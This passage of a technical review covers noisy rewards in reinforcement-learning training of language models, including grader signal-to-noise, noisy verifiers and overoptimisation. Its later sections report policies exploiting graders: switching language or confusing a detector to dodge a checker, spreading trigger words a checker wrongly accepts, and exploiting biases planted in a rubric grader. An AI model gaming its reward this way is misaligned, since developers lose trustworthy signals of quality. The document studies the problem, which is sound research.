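If the grader gave the last response its extra tenth of a point by chance, group scaling turns that accident into a full-sized update.

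Small penalties have the same effect. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that zoom into large images, considers a group of 12 correct answers, one of which receives a tiny penalty for an extra zoom. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are wrong gets only −1.

Weighted rubrics can have this problem. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier, the optional criterion has a weight of 0.3 out of 5.3, so meeting it adds 0.06 to the reward. If eight responses are otherwise identical and the grader wrongly credits one of them with meeting this criterion, that response gets an advantage of 2.47. It would get the same advantage if it met every criterion and the other seven met none.

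Group scaling is much safer when rewards are 0 or 1. Li and colleagues show that in a group of eight containing both rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535. Group scaling can therefore change one group's weight relative to another's by at most a factor of 1.51. If the reward is the share of 40 people who named a film, group scaling can amplify one person's vote 40 times.

The effect is milder when the grader's errors are equally large in every group, because the errors themselves keep the standard deviation from becoming small. With an error of 1.2 points, three groups might look like this:

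| True spread | Observed spread | Share of the variance due to error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 80% |
| 1.8 | 2.16 | 31% |

Without group scaling, the third group, which is the most reliable, also has the most influence. Scaling gives all three groups equal influence and lowers the overall ratio of true to mistaken variance in the advantages from 0.84 to 0.44.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise argues, in general terms, that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "low-variance amplification" and lists it as one of three faults of group scaling when rewards take only a few values and vary little.

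### Does a different scale train a better policy?

Batch scaling still subtracts each group's own mean but divides by a standard deviation computed over many prompts. *ViRA* notes that this preserves the ratio between any two advantages in the batch, so trivial differences stay small relative to larger ones.

A second version, from *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of the group mean. This suits AI graders poorly. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts, so most of each advantage would reflect which prompt the response answered. The responses to an easy prompt might all be reinforced together. Over many updates this favours no response over another, but it adds noise and brings back the prompt's effect on the scores, which subtracting the group mean had removed.

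Experiments on scaling have produced conflicting results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with rewards from a reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of another benchmark, ArenaHard. In mathematics, where the rewards were exact and either 0 or 1, the division made little difference. This is the pattern one would expect if the division amplifies noise.

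*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar gain. Group scaling gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. With a fixed multiplier of 6 instead, the training reward rose faster and peaked higher, though training reward can rise without any improvement in quality.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result with a 2-billion-parameter model. They measured recall, the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the policy's list. When any title someone had suggested earned a reward of 1, recall was 22.5% with group scaling and 21.8% with batch scaling. When the reward was the share of people who had suggested the title, recall was 22.5% with group scaling and 22.0% with batch scaling. Group scaling therefore had higher recall even with fractional rewards, which are the ones it should distort.

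One run with fractional rewards and group scaling broke down, and after about 850 steps its divergence from the reference model had risen from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with the same kind of reward and a control on list length. The researchers describe their 40-fold example as a worst case. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, found no significant difference between group scaling, scaling over a larger batch and no scaling. Its rewards came from automatic checks rather than a grader's opinion.

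A change of scale also makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Li and colleagues note that Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels an overall change in the size of the advantages, but not a change in their size relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A policy trained without the division may therefore do better partly because the penalty has become weaker or stronger relative to the advantages.

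Keeping the division also has a practical benefit. *Thomson* describes models that the information company Thomson Reuters trained on many kinds of task at once, each with its own reward scale. Without the division, the tasks with the most variable rewards would have dominated the updates. A fixed scale for each grader would also deal with this, and it would not magnify the small differences in groups of nearly equal responses.

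Another option is to skip groups whose rewards hardly vary. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and trains only on the top prompts that together account for a chosen share of the total variance. This improved policies in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. The filtering should also remove the worst cases of amplified noise.

With an AI grader, though, high variance can come from noise. If two prompts both have a true spread of 0.6 points, and the grader's error is 0.6 on the first and 1.2 on the second, the reward variances are 0.72 and 1.80. The filter selects the second prompt over the first, even though the second has an SNR of 0.25 and the first has an SNR of 1.

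### Measuring the noise before training

To find out how much of the variance is noise, a developer can have the grader score the same responses several times. *Thomson* sets out a procedure for this, which its researchers use to screen graders before training:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and collect several responses to each.
2. Have the grader score every response several times with identical settings.
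3. Calculate the variance of each response's scores around their own mean, and average it over all responses. This is the repeat noise, σ²_judge.
4. Pick one score per response at random and calculate the variance within each group. Averaged over groups and random picks, this is σ²_adv.

The fourth step uses single scores because training grades each response only once. Their variance is the sum of repeat noise and the stable differences between responses, so the ratio of stable differences to noise is

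SNR² = σ²_adv / σ²_judge − 1

The report defines SNR as a ratio of standard deviations, so the square of the report's SNR corresponds to the SNR used above. If single scores have a variance of 1.80 within groups and repeated scores have a variance of 0.50, the squared ratio is 2.6 and the report's SNR is 1.6.

The report explains that a ratio near one means signal and noise are similar in size, but it sets no cut-off. The researchers calculated the ratio whenever they changed the grading model, its instructions, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria it checked in one call. They rejected set-ups in which noise dominated but did not try to make the ratio as high as possible.

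These tests and comparisons with experts' judgements shaped the final design. The grader checks several related claims in one call, as long as the batch is small enough for its verdicts to stay clear. Small models grade the simple tasks, and the developers switch to a stronger model only when better instructions and rubrics have not made the scores reliable enough. They reserve full reasoning for the hardest judgements.

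The researchers say the ratio predicted whether a reward would rise during training, but they give no figures in their description of the screen. A rising reward is also a weak test, because the same grader measures it.

### What rescoring cannot detect

This ratio counts a grader's stable errors as signal. In the running example, true quality has a variance of 0.36 and the grader's error has a variance of 1.44. Suppose the error is 65% idiosyncratic and 35% repeat noise, as in Sunkavalli's essay data. The variances of these two parts are then 0.94 and 0.50, as in the example above. Rescoring would give a squared ratio of 2.6, although the real SNR is 0.25. The ratio would be infinite for a grader that always repeats its scores.

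Small changes to the input reveal some of the stable error. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes a test on 50 simulated conversations. The grader scored eight different replies to each conversation. It also scored a single reply eight times, each time after a trivial change to the conversation, such as an extra space or a different punctuation mark. The variance of these repeated scores ranged from 0 to 0.6. Comparing it with the variance across the eight different replies shows whether the grader reacts more to the replies than to the trivial changes.

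Having two graders score the same responses makes it possible to estimate each grader's idiosyncratic error. The covariance of their scores within prompts estimates the variance they share, and the rest of each grader's variance is error. In the running example, the covariance is 0.36 and the total variance is 1.80, which leaves 1.44 as error. The estimated SNR is therefore 0.36 / 1.44, or 0.25, which matches the true value.

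This estimate still counts the graders' shared error as quality. If half of the 0.36 came from both graders overrating polished prose, the real SNR would be 0.18 / 1.62, or 0.11. Only an outside standard can reveal shared error, so *Thomson* treats agreement with experts as the test of whether a reward is valid. Experts' scores can also show how poor a consistent grader's signal is. If Landesberg's reference scores were exactly right and all scores were normally distributed, GPT-5's within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with them would mean that it put a random response on the correct side of the group average about 59% of the time.

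Low noise alone doesn't make a grader good for training, because a grader can be steady by giving similar scores to everything. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, a fixed rubric was less sensitive to wording than a single overall judgement, and a yes-or-no checklist was the most sensitive. The policy's score for how well its travel plans served the group was 6.17 before training, and rose to 6.31 with the rubric, 6.50 with overall judgements and 6.28 with the checklist. These differences are small, but the scores don't follow the order of the graders' sensitivity to wording.

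The SNR also falls if the policy's responses become more alike during training. Halving the true spread to 0.3 points would cut the SNR from 0.25 to 0.06, so developers need to repeat the test on recent responses.

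## When random errors slow training and when they stop it

Many graders, including the unit tests that check programs, give a verdict of pass or fail instead of a score. Noise then takes the form of wrong verdicts. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of bad responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of good responses that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

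J = 1 − FP − FN

J is the rate at which the grader accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts good and bad responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad responses more often. If random errors flip a share e of verdicts, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrank preference rates in a reward model.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports on an AI grader that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives it a J of 0.50. On a hard problem where one response in eight is right, this grader accepts on average 0.84 right responses and 2.35 wrong ones out of every eight, so about three-quarters of the responses it rewards are wrong. The policy can still learn from these rewards because the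 grader accepts 84% of right answers and only 34% of wrong ones.

### Why the sign of J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. Let p be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are bad, and suppose the grader's error rates are the same for all good responses and for all bad ones. A good response then earns 1 − FN on average and a bad one earns FP, a difference of J. Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference alone, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), turns it into J / σ(p). In large groups, the share of bad responses changes at the rate

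dp/dt = −η · ( J / σ(p) ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the policy learns only from groups that contain both kinds of response. The other reflects how slowly a model's probabilities move when they are close to 0 or 1.

Every term on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether bad responses become more or less common. When J is above zero, they eventually disappear. When it is zero, the policy drifts, and when it is below zero, bad responses eventually dominate. Rad and colleagues call this result "rate, not fate" because a grader with a J of 0.1 should eventually produce the same policy as a perfect one, but more slowly.

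They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This estimate ignores the effect of noise on σ(p). With a perfect grader, nearly all rewards become equal as the policy approaches perfection, so σ(p) becomes small and dividing by it enlarges the penalty on the few remaining failures. A noisy grader keeps rejecting good responses, so σ(p) stays large and the last failures disappear slowly. Solving the equation for the mathematics grader above shows that reducing bad responses from 50% to 10% takes 2.2 times as many steps as with a perfect grader, and reducing them to 1% takes 4.2 times as many.

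The result also holds only if the policy sometimes produces a good response, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce, and if training has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles where reward and penalty balance, and Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on J. If half the responses are bad at the start and the penalty would leave 3% bad under a perfect grader, then by their equation the mathematics grader would leave about 10% bad, however long training lasted.

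### Tests with artificial errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated unit test results as the correct verdicts and corrupted them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with groups of eight and no penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
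|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at the boundary the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the table can't confirm that the noisy runs would have caught up, and the researchers take no position on where they would have ended. The collapse at −0.1 is also more severe than the formula predicts, since the push should be only a third as strong as at 0.3. The researchers suspect that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which ran past the length limit and scored zero even when they might have been right.

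Based on the two rows at 0.3, Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous. By their formula, however, this may be true mainly on hard prompts. When 85% of responses are bad, σ(p) is 0.44 for the grader that accepts most bad responses and 0.21 for the one that accepts none, so the policy should learn about twice as fast from the second. Once more than half the responses are good, it should learn faster from the first, which has no false negatives.

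In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics questions with PPO. They reversed the rewards of every response to a random 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, training failed, as the theory predicts for a J of zero.

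A loss of four points from such heavy noise is small compared with a gain of nearly 70, but most of that gain didn't require anyone to check the answers. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", and it peaked at 70.2% before its reasoning became too long to finish. By that comparison, correct verdicts added less than six points to the peak, and the noise removed about two-thirds of that gain.

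### One response or the whole group

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single responses to do little more than slow convergence. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of error directly and found the opposite. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed, and flipped 10% of the verdicts in four patterns. The table gives the best reward each policy reached on 90 validation problems, measured with correct verdicts.

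| What was flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every verdict in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason for the pattern. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its negative. At a flip rate of 10%, the policy gets the correct advantages 90% of the time and their negatives 10% of the time, which averages to 80% of the correct signal. Flipping single responses instead scrambles the order within the group. If one of eight responses is right, its correct advantage is 2.47. Whole-group flips reduce this to 1.98 on average, and single-response flips reduce it to 1.74.

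Single flips also create updates where there should be none. When all eight responses are wrong, flipping every verdict together still leaves them tied and the policy unchanged. But if each verdict has a 10% chance of flipping independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight verdicts is wrong, and a lone false positive gets the full advantage of 2.47. These errors favour no particular response on average, but they add noise to the update.

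AI graders often judge each response in a separate call, so their repeat noise falls on single responses. The mild results from whole-group flips are therefore too optimistic a guide for these graders. Those results are also imprecise. At a whole-group flip rate of 20%, Plesner and colleagues measured an average loss of less than one point, but the 95% interval includes a loss of almost three. At a rate of 40%, training was clearly worse.

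### Where noise lowered the result

Slower learning doesn't explain the performance losses in some other experiments well. When Lv and colleagues repeated their test with Llama-3.1-8B, the model did poorly even with correct rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. J is 0.4 in that case, and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues argue that a model needs strong reasoning abilities from its earlier training to tolerate noise. If so, a developer can't predict from J alone whether a particular policy will learn.

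The length of training matters too. One study in the survey used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Random flips lowered its policies' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study had also switched off clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about six points. Gupta and Joshi point out that these losses don't contradict Rad and colleagues, whose shared endpoint requires unlimited steps and no penalty.

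Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, flipped 25% of verdicts on single responses, which gives a J of 0.5. After 200 steps of GRPO with these verdicts, a small Qwen model averaged 32.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, up from 21.1% before training. It reached 37.4% with correct verdicts, but that run was longer, so the five-point gap reflects both the noise and the shorter training.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* is a more direct test. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training against automatic checkers. The researchers added false positives and false negatives while training two small Qwen models on school mathematics, then tried to recover the lost accuracy by sampling more responses per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more compute. Sampling more responses per prompt isn't the same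 as training for more steps, so "rate, not fate" could still hold in the long run, but a developer with a finite budget should expect a worse policy from a worse grader.

### Wrong answers the policy already gives

The most pessimistic results come from Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, rather than flipping verdicts, and then trained that model on them. An earlier study had reported good results from the same supposedly wrong labels. When Zhu and Kang rechecked those labels, they removed 16.4%, mostly because they were correct.

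With the cleaned set, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The average drop was 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%, and no level of noise was harmless. A model trained entirely on wrong answers did about as well on MATH-500 as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The training curves suggest why. Average reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the right ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. It earned reward easily and explored less. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

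When a question has a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that question each time it comes up. If a tenth of questions have wrong references and the rest are correct, the policy learns errors on that tenth even though the average J is well above zero. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the flips rewarded all wrong answers to a question equally, and an error on one question had little chance to repeat because the 150 steps shown covered at most about 19,000 of 57,000 questions. Zhu and Kang instead trained for three passes through the data with the same wrong references each time.

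For a wrong label to influence this kind of training, the policy also has to be able to generate responses that match it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe. If the policy never matches the label, no response is rewarded and the policy isn't updated. This helps explain why a model's own mistakes make such harmful labels. It fits less well with another of Zhu and Kang's results, in which training with random numbers as reference answers left the model performing well below its starting point. Group scaling may be part of the explanation, because a single lucky match in their groups of 16 would get an advantage of 3.75.

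Gupta and Joshi reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic papers by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. They argue that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Zhu and Kang themselves say that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which make the same mistake every time. AI graders fall between these two cases, since their scores vary when they grade the same response again, but each grader also has consistent errors of its own.

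Human errors can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, found mistakes in 62% of them, and corrected them. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original.

### Models that improve on random rewards

A policy may improve under noisy rewards without learning from them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so under Rad and colleagues' theory the model should have learned nothing from them.

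The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that clipping favours responses the model was already likely to give, which for this model means reasoning in the style of computer code. A third group of researchers rejects the clipping explanation because they found gains in other model families and judged the effect of clipping too small to explain them. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of reasoning task.

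An experiment on noise needs a run with uninformative rewards for comparison. Rad and colleagues included one, and it gained 0.6 points, so the larger gains at positive J probably came from the verdicts. Many other studies are harder to interpret. Of the 46 in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Errors that cluster within a group

The theory assumes that the verdicts on one group are independent, but those of real checkers are not. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on responses to the same mathematics problem. The errors depended on the form of the answer, as would happen if a checker couldn't read a certain notation and rejected every response that used it. Groups with identical rewards were about 6.5 times as common as the researchers' independent model implied. That model assumed equally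 difficult problems, so real differences in difficulty could also explain the excess.

Clustered errors aren't necessarily worse than independent ones. Plesner and colleagues worked out what happens to the advantages in the extreme case, where the grader judges all the right responses in a group alike and all the wrong ones alike. With the error rates of the mathematics grader, 56% of groups would keep the correct advantages, 5% would have them reversed, and in 39% every response would get the same verdict, so the policy would learn nothing from them. The average is still 0.50 of the correct signal, but much of the noise now causes missed updates instead of misleading ones.

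The benefit depends on the errors changing each time the policy sees a prompt. A checker that can't parse a notation will misgrade the same problems in every pass, and the policy may never learn to solve them.

### Graders of open-ended work

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a response is right or wrong and researchers can add errors at a known rate. Lv and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons on open-ended requests. They trained three reward models that identified the more helpful response with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy, used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% reward model had a net lead of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% model, but 25% over the one trained with the 65% model.

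If the errors were equally common in both directions, those accuracies would correspond to J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. But the weakest reward model's scores also varied much less, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this from the effect of accuracy. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a policy reached 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model graded it by predicting the test results, compared with 0.900 when it was graded by real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the grader's rewards kept rising, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the grader's errors.

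When a grader scores responses against a rubric, its J can differ between criteria. Meeting a criterion raises the average reward by its weight times the grader's J on that criterion. If J is the same for all criteria, random errors shrink all the weights by the same proportion. Otherwise they change the relative weights, which can change what the policy learns to do. Suppose an essential criterion, that a dose is correct, has a weight of 1.0 and a J of 0.2 because the grader has little medical knowledge. An optional criterion, that the answer includes a summary, has a weight of 0.3 and a J of 0.9. Their effective weights are 0.20 and 0.27, so the policy gets more reward on average for adding a summary than for correcting the dose.

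Gupta and Joshi cite a weak rubric grader that, judged against a panel of stronger models, wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%, which gives a J of 0.83. On science criteria the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, for a J of 0.76. Both values are far above the threshold at which random errors should stop learning. In another study they cite, however, graders with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those at 92% or more improved it. If errors are equally common in both directions, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, which is also far above the threshold.

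One possible reason is that J doesn't stay fixed. The survey describes a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. If the grader also rejected 16% of right responses from both models, its J would fall from 0.52 to 0.01. Such a grader would look useful if measured before training, but its verdicts would carry almost no information once the policy had become that strong.

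## How training exploits one grader's peculiarities

A grader's J can also fall because the policy learns to produce responses that the grader wrongly accepts. Part of the problem appears before the policy learns anything, as soon as someone picks the highest-scoring response.

### Why the winning response is usually overrated

Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to one prompt and a grader picks the one it scores highest. As in the earlier examples, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the grader's errors, which are unrelated to quality, have a standard deviation of 1.2. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 1.44), or about 1.34. The highest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response scores about 2.4 points above average.

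To find how much of this lead is real, multiply it by quality's share of the variance, a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived for independent, normally distributed errors:

true lead = score lead × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

Quality's share is 0.36 / 1.80, or 20%, so the winner is only about 0.5 points better than average. The other 1.9 points are error. The grader's errors average zero over many responses, but the response with the highest score is likely to be one that the grader overrated. More choice widens the gap:

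| Responses to choose from | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average | Quality of the best response available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Having the same grader score the winner again would reveal only part of the error. If 35% of the error variance is repeat noise, as in the essay data, that grader would score the winner 1.7 points above average the second time. A different grader that shared none of the first one's errors would score it about 0.5 points above average.

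Quality still rises from row to row. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind reduce how much quality improves when selecting for higher scores, but can't make quality fall as the score rises.

### When large errors are not rare enough

If the grader's errors aren't normally distributed, choosing from more responses can lower the winner's quality. Suppose the grader is exactly right about 96% of responses and overrates the other 4% by 6 points, whatever their quality. The errors still have a standard deviation of about 1.2. With eight responses to choose from, the winner is on average 0.63 points better than the average response, compared with 0.38 if the errors were normally distributed. With 32 responses, 73% of groups contain at least one overrated response, and an overrated response wins in those groups. The winner's average advantage drops to 0.49 points, compared with 0.56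 for normally distributed errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the extreme case. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If such errors are independent of quality, and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error, then demanding ever higher scores brings expected quality back toward the average for all responses, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, demanding higher scores raises expected quality indefinitely.

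A penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent this exploitation when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000 points. A policy that produces such responses once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least a point of average reward. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model is only about 0.013, compared with 1.8 for picking the best of 16 responses. If the policy instead produced responses with errors above 10,000 points once in 10,000 times, it would gain as much with a divergence of about 0.002.

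A rating from 1 to 10 or a share of rubric criteria has a maximum, which rules out this extreme. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Experiments had already shown that extra training against a reward model could reduce quality, which should never happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality.

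When the size of a grader's errors depends on the quality of the response, the errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In one example, the grader judges very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large errors, in both directions, on middling ones. The responses with very high scores are then middling ones that the grader overrated.

### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues, who gave overoptimisation its standard description, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then trained policies against these smaller models, or used the models to pick the best of n responses.

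The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the true score under reinforcement learning follows the curve

R = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets how much quality early training gains, and β sets how soon further training loses it. Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that there was no explicit formula for this effect. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping early.

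The labels in these experiments contained no mistakes, because each one favored the response that the large model scored higher. The decline therefore came from what the smaller models failed to learn from correct labels. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training will then lengthen the policy's answers past the point where that is true.

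Policies trained directly on preference labels, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to these policies, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline in quality.

### How a rewarded feature spreads

When the grader's own score is the reward, its stable errors can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses have some feature, that the grader gives them a bonus of b points, and that the feature lowers their true quality by c points. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a penalty of strength τ scales each response's starting probability in proportion to exp(r/τ). If responses with and without the feature are otherwise alike, training therefore multiplies the odds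 of the feature by

exp( (b − c) / τ )

With b = 1, c = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, this factor is 148, and the feature's frequency rises from 1% to 60%. The average reward rises by 0.3 points and average quality falls by 0.3. The grader hasn't changed, but it now misjudges 60% of responses instead of 1%.

A feature that the grader favors spreads during training whenever the bonus it earns is larger than the harm it does. Errors that aren't tied to a recurring feature, such as repeat noise, can't spread this way.

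Once nearly every response has the feature, the bonus for it cancels out within each group. The policy still keeps the feature, because a response without it would score lower than the rest.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grading errors with errors that a policy can learn to trigger. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, a task on which they could check every answer and choose which errors to introduce. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

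Moderate random errors mainly delayed learning, in line with the theory based on J. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a common format also caused only a delay, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Two policies kept learning even when the checker rejected every answer in English. One switched to another language, and the other found a way to confuse the language detector.

Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly all responses earned the reward by about step 50 and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

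The two words had such different effects because each brought a whole way of answering with it. The first went with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the second went with a method that usually gave wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the correct advantages of all responses that contained a trigger. They call the result the trigger's conditional advantage. In tests with many three-token triggers, it and the trigger's starting frequency largely explained what happened:

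| Trigger at the start | Goes with right answers | Goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy reaches a plateau | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger often spreads, and accuracy reaches a plateau | The trigger usually dies out |

The collapse also shows where the theory of random errors stops applying. This checker never rejected a right answer, so its J could fall to zero but not below. If its errors had been random, the worst outcome would have been that learning stopped. But the policy could choose wrong responses that were certain to earn the reward.

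The checker's error rate before training was also a poor guide to the policy's accuracy afterward. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained policy was less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed its answers in one direction.

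These were artificial errors on a simple task, and natural ones aren't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, these tests raised the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on new problems, and they didn't accept wrong programs more often over 800 steps. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten runs collapsed although all ten used the same AI grader and mathematics problems, so chance matters too.

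### Biases planted in an AI grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each response against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the sum of the two as its reward. The researchers also tracked the first grader's score separately.

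The researchers planted four biases (for certain words, a tone, self-praise and a format) in each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

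| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
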